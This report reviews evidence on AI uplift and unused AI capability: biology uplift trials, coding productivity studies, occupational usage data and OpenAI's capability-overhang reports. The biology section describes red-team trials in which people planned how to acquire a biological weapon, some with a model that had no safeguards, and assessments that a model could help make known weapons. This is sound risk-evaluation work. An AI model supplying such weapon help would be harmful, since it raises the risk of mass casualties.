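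How large a change must be to matter depends on the harm. A college that wants to train laboratory technicians would care about the gain in percentage points. For a catastrophe, even a small absolute change can be important. If 100 people a year attempted something with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, doubling that chance would add one success every ten years, which would be serious if each success killed thousands. A trial with 153 people could not detect such a change.

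The trial also left out parts of the real problem. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or combine the tasks into one project. These omissions probably made success easier in both groups, but the trial provides little evidence about whether AI would help with the missing parts.

Some of the models' ability may have gone unused. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the models often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences. So the novices' poor use of the models explains only part of the result.

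These models all date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The result is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not make novices competent at laboratory work that summer, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Work at a computer and work by experts

Novices gained far more when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that access to AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of biology tasks (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two groups were compared. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models.

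The two trials are compatible if AI helps mainly with knowledge and planning, while laboratory work also requires manual skill. A risk model would then apply the larger uplift to the planning steps and the smaller one to the practical steps. Applying the factor of 4.16 to the whole chain of steps would probably overestimate the risk.

Developers have often tested only planning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The indicator lists no such trial for the other six companies it examined. In 2026, Anthropic included two more uplift trials in the system card for Mythos Preview, its report on the model's tests. One covered virology protocols and the other a catastrophic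 biological scenario.

By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that its newer model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR notes in an outside review that the assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work. A trial with novices cannot test this, because experts already have the practical skills the novices lacked and can recognise a wrong answer.

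Evidence from programming suggests that the difference could be large. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 software developers. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, AI had raised productivity by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for experienced ones, yet only the experienced programmers became more productive. The tools have changed a great deal since 2024, and the result may not apply to biology, but it is a reason to run uplift trials with experts too.

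### More code, but not much more software in use

There is far more data on ordinary work than on attacks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase reached 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

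The gains shrank as work moved towards a finished product. MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

Their explanation is that people still have to do other parts of the work, and that AI is a poor substitute for them there. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0 would mean that it cannot do so at all. In a standard economic formula with equal weights on the two inputs (the weights are only for illustration), an elasticity of 0.25 gives

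output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the work that AI does and H the work that people do, both starting at 1. If A rises by 180 per cent, to 2.8, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even with unlimited AI work, it would rise by no more than 26 per cent. But if people also found a way to double H, output would be about 2.3 times its original level. As with the attack on the hospital, much of the effect of an ability can be delayed until someone removes a bottleneck elsewhere.

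### Tasks AI could do and tasks people use it for

A 2026 study by Anthropic measured unused ability across the whole economy. It took ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task in about 800 occupations, then checked which of those tasks appeared in people's use of Claude. In computing and mathematics, models could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks, but people's use of Claude covered 33 per cent.

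The 61-point difference can't all be counted as unused ability. Anthropic gives half weight to tasks people do together with Claude and does not count the use of other companies' models, so the 33 per cent figure understates how much people use AI. The ratings of what is possible date from early 2023 and are judgements, not test results. Some tasks may also be missing from the usage data because the models can't really do them.

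Other tasks are missing from AI usage data for reasons unrelated to ability, such as legal limits, the need for special software, or a requirement that a person check the work. For example, a model could plausibly speed up the authorisation of repeat prescriptions, but Anthropic has not seen Claude used for this.

The same study offers some support for looking at use. US government forecasts of job growth to 2034 were slightly lower for occupations where people already use Claude more, but showed no such relationship with ratings of theoretical ability alone. These are only forecasts, though, and Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations and only tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into them.

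These obstacles slow down ordinary work more than they prevent misuse. A criminal does not need legal approval, a reliable product or customers, and may accept a tool that fails most of the time if he can check its results. But he may still lack skilled accomplices or a way to launder money. The studies of work are therefore good evidence that there can be a large gap between what a model can do and its effect in the world, but they do not measure that gap for attackers.

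### The cost of leaving useful abilities unused

Most unused abilities are not dangerous, and leaving them unused means people miss out on their benefits. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) instead defines it by how typical users use the tools. These definitions differ because someone can use a tool heavily and get little value from it.

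OpenAI measures use by counting the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many of these tokens as the median user. Among active users of ChatGPT's business version, 19 per cent had never used data analysis and 14 per cent had never used a reasoning model, though they had access to both.

OpenAI accepts that token counts are an imperfect measure. They show that people use the product very differently, but the median user may have easier questions. In Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief describes the same sevenfold difference as a difference in how much "intelligence" people use, which makes a measure of computation sound like a measure of results. This is risky, since a large increase in activity in the software study produced a much smaller increase in releases.

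OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people should use AI more. Its report promotes the company's own programmes for governments, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the report for never mentioning how much OpenAI would gain. Simo, an OpenAI executive, is more direct in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, where she writes that the leader in AI will be the company that turns research into useful products.

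The lost benefits may still be real. OpenAI describes a Dutch doctor who uses ChatGPT to draft replies to patients, then checks and edits them. This saves an estimated third of her time. Hers is a single case chosen by the seller, but if other doctors could save even a tenth of their time and don't, their patients miss out on a benefit.

A risk assessment should include these losses when the same ability can help both attackers and defenders. In the hospital example, the model raised the expected number of successful attacks from 12.5 to 18.75 a year. If the hospitals also used it to find and fix their own flaws, and this lowered the chance of another step succeeding from 50 to 30 per cent, the number would fall to 11.25. Blocking the ability for everyone would then leave the hospitals slightly worse off than letting both sides use it, because the number would return to 12.5. If the chance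 fell only to 40 per cent, there would be 15 attacks a year, and blocking would be better.

Safety research also loses when useful abilities go unused. In work on risk models for cyberattacks, for example, each human specialist had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, and only 9 of the 43 people invited agreed to take part. Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the specialists in the remaining eight scenarios, which might otherwise have had no estimates. In the scenario that people had also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average. But some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, so its estimates for the other eight scenarios may understate the risk.
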